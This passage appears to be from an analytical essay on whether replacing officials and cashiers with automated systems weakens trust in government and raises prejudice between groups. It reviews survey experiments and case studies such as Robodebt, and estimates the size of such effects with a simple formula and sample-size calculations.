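Research on *procedural justice*, most closely associated with the American psychologist Tom Tyler, finds that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they think the official heard their side, applied the rules evenly and treated them with respect. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites Tyler's work for a link between perceived fairness and both the legitimacy of government and obedience to the law. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, though, and people who already trust the authorities may remember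 their treatment more favourably. The theory also doesn't settle whether automation does harm, because a program can't listen with sympathy but can apply the same rule to everyone without getting angry.

### How far public offices have moved to AI

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, publishes unusually detailed figures on automation. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month to its national number in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). That would be about half of the 68 million callers the agency served in 2025, but the figure may be too high because until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses, and one call can contain several. AARP, an American organization for older people, reports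 that automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025, or 31 percent. By June 2026 the share was nearly 40 percent, according to the Social Security Administration (2026). The agency had also used software to process more than 340,000 claims for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, from application to decision.

Social Security field offices still served nearly 30 million visitors in fiscal 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). That is about one visit a year for every nine American adults, while the imagined shopper has about 520 service encounters a year. Automating benefits offices would remove few encounters, so any harm would have to come from the importance of each one.

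The agency credits its digital strategy with cutting the average time to answer a call from 28 minutes in 2024 to 5.6 minutes in 2026. This average understates how long callers wait, because a caller who accepts a callback counts as having waited zero minutes. In September 2025 the official average was 7 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. Around 25 million calls that year ended without service.

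Employees deserve some of the credit that the agency gives to technology for shorter waits. The average wait fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in July 2025, the month the agency began moving about 1,000 field-office employees a day onto the phones. Those employees could not serve visitors on those days. The agency also learns less about calls in which no employee took part, because it offers its post-call survey only to callers who have spoken to an employee and gathers opinions of the automated service through its website.

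KFF Health News reports that people have complained on the Social Security Administration's Facebook page about its phone bot, and that lawmakers and former employees fear Social Security will become "less human". Wagner (2026) reports in *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano’s vow* that in July 2026 Democratic senators demanded an explanation for field-office closures.

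Britain has mostly used AI to answer questions. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked a chatbot 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The government added the chatbot to its mobile app in May 2026, when the app had 563,000 registered users, who have to opt in to use the chatbot, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). At most about 1 percent of British adults could have used it at that point. The government plans a more conversational version by March 2027.

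The Dutch government has gone furthest in tying AI to job cuts. Its October 2026 plan would cut 25,000 civil service posts, about 15 percent of the total, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). The plan exempts the police and defence. Many civil servants never deal with the public, so the number of lost posts is a poor guide to how many public service counters would close.

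Citizens are also using AI to deal with government. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions, of AI-assisted requests overwhelming a public service. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. An AI agent that explains the rules and fills in the form could make the state fairer to people who can't manage the paperwork. But the quickest way to limit a flood of requests is to add a fee or some other obstacle, which keeps out the same people.

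### Comparing human and automated officials

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how AI in public offices affects trust. Each of their 1,198 British participants read one description of tax administration, one of benefit approval and one of bail decisions. In some versions, officials did the work as they do now. In others, AI did it, and the text described the advantages. The remaining versions added a paragraph about one risk: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

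Reading about government use of AI and its benefits raised trust in government by 0.36 standard deviations (σ) compared with reading about human officials, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control over government by 0.25σ. When the text mentioned any of the risks, trust fell below its level among people who read about human officials, and the sense of lost control rose by 0.84σ to 0.89σ. About two thirds or more of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

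Only some of the outcomes in this experiment concern legitimacy. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which is close to a measure of satisfaction. The questions on control, including one about "anonymous forces", come closer to measuring whether people still see the government as theirs. On that reading, AI can make people more content with government while weakening its claim to rule them.

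The design was biased against AI, however, because the human version had no added paragraph about the faults of human officials. A description of a prejudiced or exhausted caseworker might have alarmed people too. Participants also answered questions immediately after reading about AI, which is very different from dealing with it for years.

Henning and Langenbach (2024) found in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* that much of the objection to automated decisions disappears when the state gives proper reasons. They showed 4,250 Germans official decisions about an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Half saw decisions signed by an official, and half saw decisions described as fully automated. Some decisions came without reasons, some with general rules, and some with an explanation of the particular case.

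Without reasons, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than human decisions on a seven-point scale. With reasons specific to the case, the gap was about 0.2 points. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the gap shrank from roughly 0.44 to 0.15 standard deviations. For university admission, the gap with reasons was too small to distinguish from zero. People rated an automated decision that explained why the applicant had failed about 0.64 points fairer than a human decision that gave no explanation.

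This result counts against the idea that people need to deal with a human, but only for decisions that arrive by letter. Nobody in the experiment spoke to an official, so even people whose cases were decided by a human had no chance to be heard, which is the most important element in procedural justice theory. Talking to an official in person might have widened the gap again, or narrowed it if the official was rude.

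People tend to see fully automated decisions as the least legitimate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which participants consistently saw such decisions as illegitimate, but accepted AI more readily when it supported human decision-makers. In a Belgian experiment described in the same review, telling people about the ethical safeguards on government AI hardly changed their trust, which depended more on their existing attitudes. *Algorithmic governance* (2025), a Finnish experiment on child protection, found that human discretion and transparency both made automated decision-making seem more legitimate, with larger effects among administrators than among citizens.

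Henning and Langenbach cite research that found people sometimes prefer a machine to a person in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. One plausible reason is that an official's discretion can help or harm them. Parents who want a daycare place may hope an official will bend a rule for them, whereas a driver who expects the police to be biased may be glad to deal with a camera. If so, the people with most to gain from automated government include those whom officials have treated worst, much as Black ride-hailing passengers may gain from driverless cars.

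### Officials from one's own group and from others

Researchers who study *representative bureaucracy* ask whether public bodies work better, or win more trust, when their staff resemble the public. Some focus on *symbolic representation*. For example, a Black citizen might trust a benefits office more because Black people work there, even if they treat her as other staff would.

The effect seems real but small. *Does symbolic representation matter?*, a meta-analysis of 286 effect sizes, found a positive but weak association between the make-up of the staff and outcomes of this kind. The association was stronger for front-line staff than for managers. It was also stronger in experiments than in observational studies, so it may be weaker in ordinary life than in survey scenarios. *Bureaucracy, Democracy, and Race* (2021) argues that the benefit depends on officials treating people reasonably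 well, so an unhelpful official from one's own group may do nothing for trust.

The goodwill may also not extend from the individual to the institution, just as goodwill toward one member of an ethnic group may not extend to the whole group. In an experiment with Americans of Mexican, Cuban and Puerto Rican descent, a shared Latino identity made people judge a police officer more favourably but did not change their trust in the police as an institution.

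Most of this research concerns people who meet officials from their own group, whereas Agar's argument depends on encounters between different groups. The research's clearest implication is that automating interviews for government benefits could slightly reduce Black applicants' trust in the state, because Black Americans hold so many of those interviewing jobs. Automation would also remove one of the few settings in which a white applicant depends on the judgment of a Black professional. Evidence from the Israeli clinics suggests that such encounters can improve attitudes, although a patient who needs treatment may leave happier than an applicant whose claim has failed.

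People may care more about an official's social group once AI does the technical work. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* reports experiments in the Norwegian Citizen Panel, a national survey. When officials used AI, participants cared less about their expertise and sometimes wanted officials more similar to themselves. If public offices acted on that preference, people's remaining encounters with officials would less often be with someone from a different group. However, in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey found that people preferred officials from minorities when choosing between officials and AI systems with varying characteristics. People may be more tolerant in survey answers than in person.

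### When local services close

Election results give some evidence of how people respond when the state cuts local services. *Geographies of discontent* (2024) studied an Italian reform that reduced access to public services in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents. Support for the far right in national elections rose there compared with unaffected municipalities. Residents also became more worried about immigration, and far-right parties increasingly linked public services to immigration in their rhetoric. Both changes could happen without residents having less contact with immigrants, because people who have to share a scarcer service can come to see newcomers as rivals for it.

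Denmark closed 315 schools and 30 hospitals between 2005 and 2019. The Loop's *School and hospital closures increase support for right-wing populist parties* attributes the rise in support partly to a sense that politicians are arrogant and out of touch. In France, however, closing a municipality's only school raised the far-right vote by about half a percentage point and the left's vote by almost a full point. Closures had no such effect in places with several schools. Losing the last local service therefore seems to turn voters against those in power more than against immigrants.

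Replacing a clerk with a chatbot differs from closing a school because it can improve access for people who are comfortable using the chatbot, which is available at night and in villages that never had an office. If it shortens queues, it may even ease the rivalry over scarce services that the Italian parties exploited. The closures are more relevant when a government introduces a chatbot and then shuts the office as a result. Residents without a smartphone would lose the service, and the rest would still see an empty building on the main street.

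### Robodebt and the missing official

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, caused two kinds of harm that critics of automated government often treat as one. The scheme used simple rules, not modern AI. It compared the income that people on benefits reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, and often assumed they had earned that annual income evenly across the year.

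Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no earnings. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and to owe the state money. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people by averaging income this way.

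Robodebt's false debts came from a wrong rule, and a clerk applying it by hand would have produced the same figures. The lack of staff did separate harm. Welfare staff had previously asked employers for records before claiming a debt, but under Robodebt the recipient had to prove the debt wrong, usually online. Australia's ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters had left out the phone number of the team handling the debts, so even people who had kept their payslips had trouble finding anyone to show them to.

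The second harm can also occur where no rule is wrong. *'Trapped in AI loop'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 28 Belgian ombudsman services warned in October 2026 that rigid websites and chatbots were leading people to give up on asserting their rights. The services received 117,000 questions and complaints in the previous year, 36,000 of them about public services. These totals cover every kind of grievance, so they don't measure how many people failed to get help because of an automated system, and they exclude people who gave up before complaining.

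Putting an official back in the process does not by itself fix either harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, software helped choose which families to investigate, but officials handled the files. They wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, often demanding full repayment over a small mistake on a form. Parents could reach these officials, but the officials applied the same harsh rules and could not or would not correct the decision.

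## How large the loss could be

An unhelpful public office can weaken cohesion whoever works there, but Agar's claim concerns prejudice between groups. The results of the contact studies allow a rough estimate of how much prejudice would rise if automation removed service encounters:

Loss = f × c × a × E

E is the effect of arranged contact on prejudice, in standard deviations. The other three terms scale it down. f is the share of a person's contact with other groups that automation removes. c is the strength of a service encounter relative to arranged contact, so c = 0.25 means a service encounter reduces prejudice a quarter as much. a is the share of the past reduction in prejudice that disappears when the contact stops.

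The formula assumes that all of a person's present contact with other groups has done as much good as one programme of arranged contact. That contact could have done much more good over a lifetime, or much less.

### Three cases

| Case | f | c | a | E (σ) | Loss (σ) | Percentage points on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
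| High | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Middle, with a smaller f | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| High, with a smaller f | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 2 |

In the low case, service encounters have no effect on prejudice, so losing them does no harm. Meleady and colleagues followed students and found no visible link between changes in their casual contact and changes in their attitudes, which fits this case.

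In the middle case, the loss is 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.08 = 0.01σ. If half of a population would accept an immigrant as a neighbour, the share would fall to 49.5 percent, so one person in 200 would change their answer. In the high case, the loss is 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.29 = 0.145σ, and about one person in 14 would change their answer, which would be a large shift for any single cause. The high case is about 14 times the middle one because c is four times as large and E is about 3.6 times as large.

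### Which inputs are measured

Only E comes from randomized experiments. Lowe estimates it at 0.08σ for preregistered studies, and Clochard at 0.29σ for all in-person studies. Using Clochard's figure for registered studies alone, 0.15σ, would cut the high case by about half.

The value of 0.5 for f is deliberately high. The imagined shopper lost 40 percent of service encounters with other groups, but only 2 to 16 percent of all contact with them. The last two rows of the table use the top of that range. Surveys can't determine the figure. According to a European Commission infographic (2021) based on a Eurobarometer survey, about four in ten Europeans interact with immigrants every day, most often at work or in the neighbourhood. But "neighbourhood" includes parks and streets as well as shops and restaurants. Researchers could measure f directly by having shoppers use an app like the one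 Keil and colleagues tested, before and after a supermarket replaces its tills.

The value of c is a guess, because the evidence is consistent with almost any value from below zero to above one. Shulman and colleagues cite surveys in which people with more casual contact, on the street or in shops, had better attitudes towards other groups. They also cite a study by Boin and colleagues in which people reported less prejudice than usual when they reported more good contact than usual. Both findings suggest that c is above zero, but neither shows whether the contact or the better attitudes came first, and in Boin's study a good mood could have improved people's reports of both.

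Doorstep canvassing provides a rough check because a canvasser's visit is about as brief as a purchase. Lowe reanalysed two experiments to isolate the effect of the canvasser's identity. Meeting a transgender canvasser improved attitudes by 0.1σ at the first follow-up, but later effects were close to zero. Meeting an immigrant canvasser worsened attitudes by 0.05σ (standard error 0.02σ). Dividing the 0.1σ improvement and the 0.05σ decline by 0.08σ gives a c of 1.25 for the first experiment and about −0.6 for the second.

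No study has measured *a*. Experiments offer only indirect evidence. Of Lowe's 41 experiments, 30 measured at least some outcomes after a delay, so any effects they found then had lasted for a while. Clochard finds that effects do not fade with time, although he warns that researchers may be more likely to follow people up when the first results look good. Some gains do fade, including the change in Norwegian recruits' views on gender. The lasting friendships from the West Bengal youth camps can't show what happens when contact stops, because friends keep meeting.

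Setting a to 1 is the pessimistic choice. If half of the gain survived, a would be 0.5 and every loss in the table would halve.

### When losing contact would reduce prejudice

Some encounters go badly, and removing those should help. Let q be the share of good and bad encounters that are bad, leaving out the neutral ones. Suppose a bad encounter does k times as much harm as a good one does good, and a good one has strength s. The average strength is then:

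c = s × (1 − (1 + k) × q)

In the British diaries, White participants recorded about 18 good encounters in shops for every bad one, so q, the share of encounters that are bad, is about 5 percent. In the largest review of negative contact, bad encounters correlated with prejudice about 1.7 times as strongly as good ones did, so k is about 1.7. With these values, c is 0.86s, which means bad encounters cancel only about a seventh of the benefit.

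That value of k is probably too low. A correlation depends on how much people differ in their contact, and people differ less in how many bad encounters they have because such encounters are rare. If they differed only a quarter as much, k would be 6.8 and c would fall to 0.59s. Contact in shops would do more harm than good only if a bad encounter did over 18 times as much harm as a good one does good, which seems unlikely. In streets, parks and buses, good encounters outnumbered bad ones by between 4 and 5 to 1, so contact there would do more harm than good if k were 6.8. *Ethnic Diversity, Inter-group Attitudes and Countervailing Pathways* also treats positive and negative contact as opposing influences in workplaces and neighbourhoods.

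If service encounters instead did as much harm as meeting the immigrant canvasser, the loss would be 0.5 × (−0.05σ) = −0.025σ, so automation would reduce prejudice by a little over one percentage point. Outright harm is rare in arranged contact, where only 8 of Clochard's 209 outcomes were significantly negative. But the two papers with the lowest results of his 61 are the Boston platform experiment and the Kabul waiting-room experiment, in which people shared a place without having to deal with one another.

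The formula also leaves out the encounters that remain, which at self-checkout are mostly about problems. If a shop removes a hundred pleasant exchanges and adds five disputes over unscanned items, f includes only the hundred lost exchanges.

### Effects on norms

The formula adds up changes in individuals, but prejudice also depends on what other people seem to think. *Inclusive social norms and nationals' positive intergroup orientations toward refugees* distinguishes *descriptive norms* (what most people do) from *injunctive norms* (what people think one ought to do). A shopper who watches every customer in a queue be polite to an immigrant cashier sees evidence of both norms, even without speaking to the cashier.

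According to Lowe, experiments that assign contact to individuals can miss such effects for two reasons. Participants may influence friends in the control group, which shrinks the measured difference. And participants who change their minds may still go along with a village that disapproves of the outgroup.

If each person's prejudice rises by their own loss plus a fraction m of the average rise around them, the total rise is the individual loss divided by (1 − m). With m = 0.5, the middle loss would double to 0.02σ, and with m = 0.8 it would reach 0.05σ, or 2.5 percentage points. Norms would therefore have to be very strong to turn the middle case into a large effect.

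*Where you live matters more than who you know* reports that in post-war societies, the amount of contact in a person's area predicted reconciliation better than the person's own contact did. But places with more contact may have been friendlier to begin with.

An experiment in Nigeria gives better evidence because it assigned whole communities at random. Lowe describes how Grady and colleagues assigned ten communities with conflict between farmers and herders to an 18-month programme and five others to a control group. Committees of farmers and herders spent money on projects such as boreholes, and community leaders received mediation. Attitudes improved even though most residents took no part, and more herders visited the farmers' markets. The programme shows that norms can shift across a community, but the money and mediation may have had more effect than the contact, and the experiment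 covered only 15 communities.

Other results are less encouraging. A 12-week programme that brought Lebanese and Syrian teenagers together had mostly no effect on their parents, whom researchers also surveyed. *Rearranging the Desk Chairs* found that the ethnic mix of a whole year group made no difference to discrimination.

Norms can also change without any contact between groups. In an experiment by Webb in Chennai, India, which Lowe also describes, participants hiring someone to deliver groceries were 32 percent less likely to choose a transgender worker than another worker. The gap disappeared among participants who first discussed their hiring decisions with two neighbours, because most of what the neighbours said favoured transgender workers. If conversations among neighbours matter this much, a town's norms could stay the same after it loses its cashiers, or get worse even if it keeps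 them.

### People with little other contact

The share of contact with other groups that a person loses, f, varies widely around the average. A retired woman might meet members of other groups only at the till of one supermarket. If the supermarket replaces its cashiers, her f is 1, and with the other inputs at their middle values, her loss is 0.02σ, or one percentage point. A city worker with many colleagues who loses 2 percent of contact with other groups loses 0.0004σ, one-fiftieth as much.

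Many people may be closer to the retired woman's position than to the city worker's. The European Commission's figures imply that about six in ten Europeans have no immigrant friends or relatives, although some of them have immigrant colleagues.

Unequal losses would make the total larger only if a person's first contact with a group did more good than later contact. Otherwise the total depends on the average f. If one person in ten had an f of 1 and everyone else an f of 0.05, the average would be about 0.15, well below the 0.5 in the middle case.

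The West Bengal camps somewhat support that idea. Hindus benefited from going to a camp but gained nothing more from being in a team that was half Muslim instead of one fifth Muslim. Lowe suggests that some contact may help even when more contact does not. But the camps also included lectures on inclusive nationalism, which may explain part of the benefit.

Losses may be smaller among isolated people, because those with no friends or colleagues from other groups often live where few members of those groups live or work. The cashier there is usually from the customer's own group, so even if the customer loses a large share of their contact with other groups, they had very little to begin with.

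### Years of small encounters

Service encounters might reduce prejudice very little in a month but considerably over decades. Suppose a year of encounters reduces prejudice by 0.02σ, and 80 percent of any accumulated gain survives into the next year. The gain then levels off at 0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.1σ. If the encounters stopped, prejudice would rise by 0.02σ in the first year and by about 0.07σ over five years. A one-year study would measure only a fifth of the eventual increase.

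Some historical evidence suggests that the effects of contact accumulate. Meleady and colleagues cite research from 1946, after the American merchant marine desegregated its crews, which found that white seamen who had made more voyages with Black colleagues had better racial attitudes. But seamen who disliked working with Black colleagues may have left after a voyage or two, and a voyage involves weeks of shared work, unlike a brief exchange with a service worker.

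More recent evidence mostly counts against it. Lowe reports that local people in Afghanistan who spent over 300 hours in job training with migrants showed no change in attitudes or behaviour towards them, and the estimates were precise. The experiment could not test decades of contact, but the imagined shopper, who has 1.7 two-minute encounters a week with a cashier from another group, would need 9,000 purchases, or about a hundred years, to reach 300 hours.

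Researchers can look for slowly accumulating effects in panel studies by comparing people whose contact rises over several years with people whose contact stays level. Meleady and colleagues report that O'Donnell and colleagues did this with four large datasets and found no meaningful link between changes in contact and changes in prejudice under ordinary conditions. The University of Queensland (2025), where O'Donnell's co-author Fiona Barlow works, describes 14 such tests on adults and adolescents in New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands between 2009 and 2017, and concludes that everyday encounters are not enough to soften prejudice. These studies can't rule out that contact in childhood has lifelong effects.

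### What it would take to detect the loss

By the sample-size formula given earlier, 15.7/d², an experiment would need this many people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting each loss:

| Loss (σ) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.145 (high case) | 750 |
| 0.08 (the whole effect of arranged contact) | 2,450 |
| 0.01 (middle case) | 157,000 |
| 0.003 (middle case with a smaller f) | 1.5 million |

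An experiment on the middle case would need about 314,000 people, eight times the total in Lowe's 41 experiments. Surveying everyone beforehand could halve that number, but the experiment would still be far larger than any contact experiment so far.

Testing effects on norms would be harder still, because researchers would have to automate services in some towns and not in others. People in the same town resemble one another, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. If differences between towns accounted for 1 percent of the variation in prejudice, detecting an effect of 0.01σ would take at least 1,570 towns per group, even if researchers surveyed every resident. By comparison, Waymo's driverless taxis served 14 cities in September 2026.

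Election records are more promising for detecting effects this small, because they already cover every voter. The Swedish study of coworkers detected a difference of 0.43 percentage points in precinct votes, about the size of the middle case. But vote counts can't show whether prejudice changed.

The high case is easier to test. An experiment with about 1,500 customers, half of them randomly assigned to automated service for several months, could detect a loss of 0.145σ if it appeared in that time. A difference close to zero would rule out a quick loss of that size, but it would not rule out the middle case.
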